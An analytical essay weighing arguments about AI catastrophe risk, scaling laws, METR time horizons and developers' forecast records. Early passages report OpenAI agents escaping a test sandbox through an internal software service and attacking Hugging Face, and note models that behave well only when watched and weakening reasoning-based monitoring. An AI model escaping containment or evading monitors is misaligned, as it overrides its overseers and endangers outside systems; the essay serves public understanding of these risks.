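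Recent results in mathematics count against the expectation that AI will pull far ahead of people in only a few fields. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a mathematician doesn't need a laboratory, customers or permission, so mathematics lacks the bottlenecks they have in mind. They would be right, but they would also be conceding that AI can outperform people wherever those bottlenecks are missing, and parts of AI research and computer security may lack them too.

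The idea that people can withhold power from AI also assumes that AI cannot take it. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. They found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software, used it to move between OpenAI's systems, and reached the open internet. Nobody had decided to give them that access. The incident shows that AI can take some power without permission, but the agents were still a very long way from controlling anything a society depends on, so it doesn't show that AI could take enough power to cause a catastrophe.

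### Ordinary safeguards

If AI is a normal technology, engineers can make it safer with the methods they use for other technologies, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible, and installing the equivalent of a circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so they would rather rely on spam filters and secure browsers than on training the model to refuse. For biological weapons, they would screen people who try to buy the materials.

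Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. If a robot were asked to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. Organisations generally make a system prove itself in small jobs before they trust it with important ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a paper clip maximiser to fail long before it could do much damage. They know that some models already deceive people, but treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model for signs of deception, which the model can't easily prevent, and can use other AI systems to help.

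"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. The comparison supports doing more research, but not ignoring the risk in the meantime, because the measurements could also have shown that the asteroid would hit.

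Safety researchers have a good answer to the story about the robot, which is that it works only if an unreliable system behaves badly in the small jobs. Some models can already tell when they are being watched or tested, so a model that cheats only when it expects to get away with it might do every small job perfectly. Pachocki has warned that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models will do, which would weaken monitoring, one of the ordinary safeguards.

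The attack on Hugging Face counts against a different part of the thesis, the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

LeCun draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same event. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable", that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Much of this is plausible, since OpenAI had asked the agents to do well on a hacking test and a properly isolated network would have stopped them. But Amodei says that smaller incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If several of the world's richest technology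 companies keep failing at ordinary containment, then either they are careless or containment is harder than LeCun suggests. It will presumably become harder as agents get better at finding flaws.

Writing in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor do agree with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor think computer security is in an even worse state, and mention that the insurance market Lloyd's will not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

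They take this as a reason to strengthen the defences instead of worrying about superintelligence. But it also weakens their case for optimism, because ordinary safeguards protect people only if somebody pays for them. A safety researcher could agree with everything they say about spam filters and screening and still expect a catastrophe, because governments will not act until one has happened. They have to answer that there is time, which again depends on change taking decades.

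### Whether language models can get there

LeCun doubts the developers' forecasts for a more technical reason. He thinks that large language models, on which OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. His new company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI.

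Yann LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. By the age of four, a child has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as the largest language models have from text, and has learned from it that objects fall and that people cannot walk through walls. Hardly anyone writes such things down. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed giving machines a "world model", a component that predicts the consequences of an action so that the system can compare plans before choosing one. It would not predict every detail, just as someone who sees a glass slide off a table knows that it will break without knowing where each piece will land.

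LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000.

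The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every mistake is permanent, which is less true of current models. They can notice an error in their reasoning and go back, or run a program to see whether it works. If mistakes still compounded as LeCun describes, it would be hard to explain OpenAI's proofs or Anthropic's report of models completing software tasks that take a person 12 hours. LeCun could say that such systems are no longer pure language models, because they use tools and learn from trial and error, but then his objection would not apply to the systems developers are building.

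The argument about the physical world has held up better. Solving problems in mathematics and software is little evidence that a model could run a building site, or learn a new physical skill as quickly as a teenager learns to drive. Still, Alexander complains that Pinker has found further progress implausible at each generation of models since GPT-2 in 2019. Pinker's arguments differ from LeCun's, but that record is a reason to be wary of claims that progress will stall with the next generation, or that a model's present weaknesses are permanent.

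Even if LeCun is right, it is also unclear how much that should reassure people. As Pachocki argues, a system could be bad at housework and still be good enough at hacking and research to be dangerous. LeCun is also trying to build the kind of machine that he thinks could match people, so his lack of concern depends on a separate belief that engineers can keep such machines under control by giving them goals and limits. Safety researchers reply that developers have not managed to do this with today's simpler systems.

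### Catastrophe without extinction

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, accepts more of the warnings than LeCun does. He can imagine AI causing a catastrophe but finds human extinction implausible. A pandemic or a long power failure could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, while extinction would require something to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in bunkers.

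Reich's distinction is a serious objection to Coxon and Hubinger, who spoke of AI killing everyone. It does little to weaken the argument from testimony, whose conclusion is only that there is a serious risk of catastrophe. Safety researchers would add that most disasters leave survivors because the disaster ends, whereas an AI system that had taken control might keep acting against the survivors or keep using the land and energy they needed. That reply assumes that AI could take control, so it gives no independent reason to expect extinction. The incidents of 2026 do not settle the matter either, since they involved computer break-ins and not deaths.

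### Who should decide

Even people who believe the developers' warnings might not want the developers to choose the remedy. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that good intentions do not make it wise to let an industry design its own regulation.

Karpf criticizes the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the government can fine them. He sees Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs that pay about $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money would eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money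 would come from people who had invested heavily in Anthropic. He thinks the evaluators would probably end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron, than like modern bank supervisors.

Karpf was writing in September, and the legislation that Amodei proposed in November answers part of the objection, since it would let the authorities block a model even if its developer objected. So it is no longer fair to say that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But Zvi found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, which is the sort of thing Karpf predicted. Any regulator will also have to learn much from the companies, because they know the most about how their models fail. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* sensibly argues that the builders' warnings "should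 inform public policy, not determine it".

LeCun goes further and says that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", as quoted by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. He reasons that AI will stand between people and all the information they receive. If most people got their news and advice from two or three companies' assistants, those companies could influence what a whole country believed even if no machine went out of control.

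Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, wants many competing AI systems, including some that anyone can download, so that people can use them to check one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, as when one worm could spread through millions of Windows computers in the 2000s. Wider access would also let more people use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

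The obvious reply is that more builders means more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. Using one AI to check another helps only if they do not fail in the same way, and most developers use similar methods. Safety researchers can also point out that under a worldwide halt of the kind MIRI wants, nobody would have superintelligence, so a few companies could not control it. The objection about concentrated power is much stronger against licences that only the largest companies could obtain, although a halt would give considerable power to the governments that enforced it.

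Safety researchers also recognize the danger from concentrated power. Amodei lists AI companies among those who might seize power, and he wrote in January that it was "deeply unclear" whether existing institutions were mature enough to handle powerful AI. The two sides disagree about which danger is worse, and their remedies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever existed. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction.

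## How predictable AI progress is

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models will go on improving, and their doubts are mostly about how quickly this will change the world. Developers are confident that models will improve because past improvement has followed simple curves. One curve relates a model's prediction error to the computing power used to train it. Another tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. When developers call progress predictable, they usually mean that these curves have held so far and that they expect them to hold for a while longer.

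### Computing power and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

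Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For computing power, the relation is

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the computing power, as long as the developer divides it sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The team measured computing power in petaflop-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. By their fit, going from one petaflop-day to ten lowers the loss from about 2.66 to 2.37. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token then rises from about 7% to a little over 9%.

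That is a small improvement for ten times the cost, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The result still mattered because the trends were reliable enough for a company to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying for it. Some of them held while the quantities involved grew more than ten-million-fold.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that their law had to fail at some scale. Human language is never fully predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Their equations also contradicted each other at very large scales, where the curve for computing power predicted a lower loss than the available data could support. They estimated that the law would break down at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of computation and a trillion parameters, but thought these figures could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

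The 2020 team thought that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, so early language models learned from too little text. In 2022 another group found that the two should grow at the same rate, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The smooth relation between resources and loss still held, but a developer who followed the original law closely would have built a model too large for its training data.

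### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI tested the method when it trained GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained small models in the same way, using between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It measured their losses on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without looking at any partial results. The final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

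OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability by predicting how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to illustrate, was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

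To draw the curve, OpenAI needed problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It could therefore predict how quickly a weak ability would become a strong one, but it could not predict an ability that the small models lacked altogether. This limit matters for safety because those are the abilities for which a warning would be most useful. The company admitted that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One of its examples was a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

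Outsiders also cannot verify some of this, because OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4 was or how much computing power it used, and the published charts show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, so it doesn't show which abilities improved. A model can lower its loss a little by getting slightly better at grammar, French, chess notation and thousands of other things. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compares this with the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, were co-authors. They are among the people most closely associated with confident forecasts, and they have known about this problem since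 at least 2022.

Three-digit addition is a clear example of an ability that was hard to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect that the largest could add.

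Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one test, Word in Context, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's creators suspected that the model's design or training method was to blame, and suggested trying a different approach. But Google later trained a model of the same general type with about eight times the computing power, and it beat chance comfortably, which showed that the experts who built GPT-3 and studied its failure had misjudged what it would take to fix it.

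Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it will get 33% of the answers right, and at 95% it will get 77%. Steady improvement per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct, and found gradual improvement.

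This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that sudden gains also occur on tasks where a model chooses among a few options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used measures that give partial credit, including the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. On two large sets of exam-style questions, performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

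People often care most about the all-or-nothing score, so the dispute matters less for safety than it may seem to. A program written to break into a bank's computers either works or doesn't. If an attack needs ten steps and one failure ruins it, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in nine, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will succeed in about nine out of ten. A useful practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that a researcher could foresee this improvement by tracking the individual steps, but only if the researcher already knows which steps to track.

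### From loss to test scores

Researchers have since tried to predict particular test scores, often by forecasting a model's loss and then estimating the matching score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

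Small choices also changed the results. For one task, changing the kind of text used to measure the loss changed which of two collections of training text looked better. Results on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an erratic one in another's, although both had trained models on some of the same data. Lourie and colleagues concluded that researchers must check for a trend in each task and setting before relying on it. Their data came from two projects, and they allowed that better methods might make such forecasts routine, so 39% is not a fixed limit on what people can predict.

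Part of the difficulty in predicting AI progress comes from multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces it to the probability that models give to wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and each wrong option 5%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model might give the right answer 30% but one wrong option 35%. The larger model would get the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer three times the probability that the small model does. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option as well as the right one.

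Newer work is more encouraging about predicting loss than about predicting abilities. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues showed that scaling laws hold even for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. But researchers have to tune the training settings very thoroughly to find these laws. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one took 256. Even then, small errors grew as the team extended the curve to larger models, so they recommend small experiments more for understanding how a design behaves than for precise forecasts.

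They also rely on the finding that two models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted what those abilities would be. A developer may therefore be able to predict its next model's loss quite accurately but still have to train the model to find out what it can do.

### How METR measures time horizons

Loss means little to people outside the field, so METR set out to measure progress in units of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans.

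METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times, with a program checking the results. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

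Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, and that its 50% horizon is 12 hours. Its odds are then even at 12 hours, two to one at 6 hours and four to one, or 80%, at 3 hours, so its 80% horizon is only 3 hours. An employer would hardly call a worker reliable if he failed half of his 12-hour assignments, so the 50% horizon makes models sound more dependable than they are.

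People also tend to misread the horizon as how long a model can work alone. A model may take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, or it may take much longer than a person would. Anthropic blurred this distinction in June when it wrote that one of its models "could work for" at least 16 hours.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they suspected it had been growing faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

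### Testing the trend

The trend can now be checked against a later model. METR's January 2026 table gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The table below projects the horizon from the earlier model's release to the later one's at three rates. Its last column starts instead from the measured 12 hours and gives the date when the horizon would reach a working month at each rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts a working month as 167 hours.

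| Doubling time | Basis | Projected horizon in February 2026 | Date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to the seven months found by Kwa and colleagues | About 3 hours | April 2028 |
| 122 days | The four months reported by Anthropic | About 7 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 | About 15 hours | January 2027 |

The long-run trend, which was the main one available when the earlier model came out, was too slow by a factor of almost four. Extrapolating it would have put a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, about 13 months late. The fastest rate comes much closer, but METR calculated it afterwards from data that covered most of the same year, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result. Horizons grew exponentially, as forecasters expected, but forecasters were wrong about the rate, which determines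 the dates.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting point. Anthropic puts the earlier model's horizon at about an hour and a half. Growing from there to 12 hours in 346 days means doubling every 115 days, while starting from 60 minutes means doubling every 97. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the recent pace, a 20% reduction sets the curve back by about a month.

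Other methods also show exponential growth but give different rates. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task lengths from the performance of AI models, without timing people on each task. By that method, horizons double about every six months, and the best model in the sample had a horizon of only about two hours. Any predicted date for month-long tasks therefore depends partly on which method the forecaster trusts.

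In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings from people and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This suggests that METR's chart exaggerates some of the progress between about 2023 and early 2025. The same problem does not account for the more recent growth, which has happened in a range where difficulty for AI rises almost regularly with the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend itself.

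Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the easiest tasks to measure are the least like professional work also applies to METR's tasks. A program can mark every one of them automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. The horizon for work that no program can mark may be much shorter, and may be growing more slowly.

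METR has run out of sufficiently long tasks. In May 2026 it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it considers higher figures unreliable with its present tasks. It published a figure for an OpenAI model in June but did not regard it as robust. Nguyen and Fithian treat the May value as the end of the series. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore stopped producing clear results just as Christiano and others began to say that progress was speeding up.

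### A broader index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses statistics similar to those behind METR's horizons, but the score's units do not correspond to human time. Epoch can therefore include tests that nobody has timed people on, though the score is harder to interpret.

GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, nearly the same pace. So the index shows one clear acceleration, in 2024, and hardly any sign of another since. Because the scale is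 partly arbitrary, the gains could still matter more and more in practice even if the score rises steadily.

Outsiders usually can't compare the computing power used to train a model with the model's abilities. Fabricio F. (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training computing power and a METR horizon. None of the closed models in the sample released in 2026 had a computing estimate. The public can see that models are improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from spending more and how much from better methods. That makes it hard to judge what would happen to progress if money or chips ran short.

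### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These curves describe progress made mostly by people, and they may become a poor guide if AI systems take over the research. Anthropic set out its evidence of such a shift in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in useful work. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that METR has found software developers overestimating how much AI helps them.

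The company also had a group of AI agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in safety research. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

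Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models were becoming useful for catching mistakes but were still much worse than good researchers at their best.

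Even very fast AI can speed up research only by a limited amount while people still do part of the work. Suppose AI does four-fifths of the work of building a model and does it ten times faster than people, while people do the remaining fifth at their usual speed. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, because its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

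If AI did all of the research, the pace would depend on whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose that the first new generation takes 12 months and that every generation doubles the speed of research. If each one requires the same amount of research, the later generations take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and the entire series fits into two years. If each generation requires twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress never speeds up. The real pace could differ from both cases, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow it however capable the AI systems were. People can therefore agree that AI is doing more and more of the research and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

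Anthropic wrote that its evidence pointed to a future in which AI automates much of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction and judge the results. It also described a more extreme future in which AI builds itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) was less cautious than Anthropic, concluding that AI that builds itself is "on the horizon".

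Anthropic's later figures suggest further automation. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An increase that large in six months is hard to dismiss. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a quarter of the projects doesn't necessarily make the company a quarter faster, especially if people still do the parts that limit the overall pace.

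In a joint paper that month, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, considered the same prospect. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Simple arithmetic gives a similar date, since a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every four months would reach 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work, in March 2028. The agreement gives the forecast only limited support, because the calculation assumes the trend holds for tasks more than 60 times longer than any METR can now measure well.

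In September, Ramez Naam looked for signs of such an explosion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and found none. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The Epoch index also barely steepened in 2026, though one would expect it to if AI were already speeding up its own development a great deal. The main contrary evidence is the private Anthropic data that Christiano and METR describe, which outsiders cannot examine. There is good public evidence that AI has sped up parts of AI research, especially programming, but much weaker evidence that models are improving faster as a result. A feedback loop could also be in its early stages without showing up in an index, since companies need time to turn faster research into a finished model.

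### What the curves leave out

A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next token, and a time horizon predicts how often it will finish a task. Neither predicts other behavior, such as whether the model will cheat to finish or notice that someone is testing it. Pachocki, whose company forecast GPT-4's loss precisely, still regards large training runs as experiments that can surprise the people who run them.

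Ganguli and colleagues thought the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was itself dangerous. Because loss is predictable, a company can be fairly confident that a larger model will be better and therefore worth the investment. But it may learn which particular abilities the model has only after building it, or after customers have started using it. They gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss almost anything, so a storytelling game had in effect given them general access to GPT-3.

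Sceptics can fairly object that if nobody can predict particular abilities, nobody can predict the dangerous ones either. This weakens any claim to know that a certain model will be able to design a plague by a certain date, but it does not help a company show that its next model will be safe. The company has to decide whether to train the model before anyone can test it, and because models have gained abilities suddenly in the past, a harmless smaller version is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe.

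In 2023 OpenAI said it hoped that publicly registering predictions before training large models would become a common goal in the field. The most useful predictions for safety would cover dangerous abilities and misbehaviour as well as test scores. A developer that repeatedly got those right would give people much better reason to trust its judgement about the next model.

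## How the developers' earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was unusually easy to check. More often, someone at an AI company says in an interview that AI will reach a loosely described level of ability within a year or two. Several of those dates have passed, so people can judge the speakers' record without understanding how the models work.

### The scoring rule

A forecast counts here if a developer, or a leading scientist working for one, publicly named an outcome and a date. If the speaker gave a range, the deadline is the end of the range. A forecast is a miss if the outcome came after the deadline, although it matters how late it was. Nothing could prove wrong a statement that something "may" or "could" happen, so such statements get no score, including OpenAI's 2023 statement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade".

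| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will read scans better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2016 | 2021 | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists | Miss |
| Musk: AI will be smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | No such system | Miss |
| Altman: the first AI agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread fast, general assistants did not | Not scored |
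| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Miss |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | As above | Not scored |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met | Hit, by its own measure |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | 2025 | Early 2027 | – | Not due |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 | – | Not due |
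| Legg: AGI, at about even odds | By 2011 | About 2028 | – | Not due |
| Amodei: models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners | March 2025 | March 2029 | – | Not due |

Only one of the four forecasts was right, which is a poor result, but four are far too few to give a reliable rate. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades famous predictions, similarly counted one hit and four misses in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The hit was a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind model did with 35 points out of 42. The ways the forecasts went wrong are more informative than the count.

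### Amodei on code

The best-known forecast in the table comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation in March 2025. Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code he meant. The most favorable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, since few companies use AI as heavily. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the forecast's September 2025 deadline. The share had been rising, so it was presumably lower at the deadline, and lower still at ordinary software companies.

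Amodei was therefore wrong about the date on either reading. But the share at Anthropic was only a few percent before February 2025, and anyone who dismissed the forecast as hype and expected little to change was more wrong than he was.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, scored many people's predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern, since what he predicted would take six months took at least 14.

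At the same event, Amodei said he was 70% or 80% confident in a much bigger forecast: within two, three or maybe four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that people can do remotely. If the four years tripled, as Todd's rule would allow, the date would move from 2029 to 2037. However, Todd's rule is based on short forecasts, and nobody knows whether longer ones run late by the same proportion.

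Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is due sooner. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to restate it precisely enough to be tested. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted what would happen before then. Redwood judged the forecast unlikely to come true.

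Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has predicted AGI in about 2028 for well over a decade, including years when few people in his field took the idea seriously. It would be remarkable if he turned out to be right, but he gives that date only about even odds, so a miss would not count heavily against him.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set its research intern target in the autumn of 2025 and declared it met on 6 September 2026. The company defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the target.

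OpenAI published a partial check ten weeks later. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

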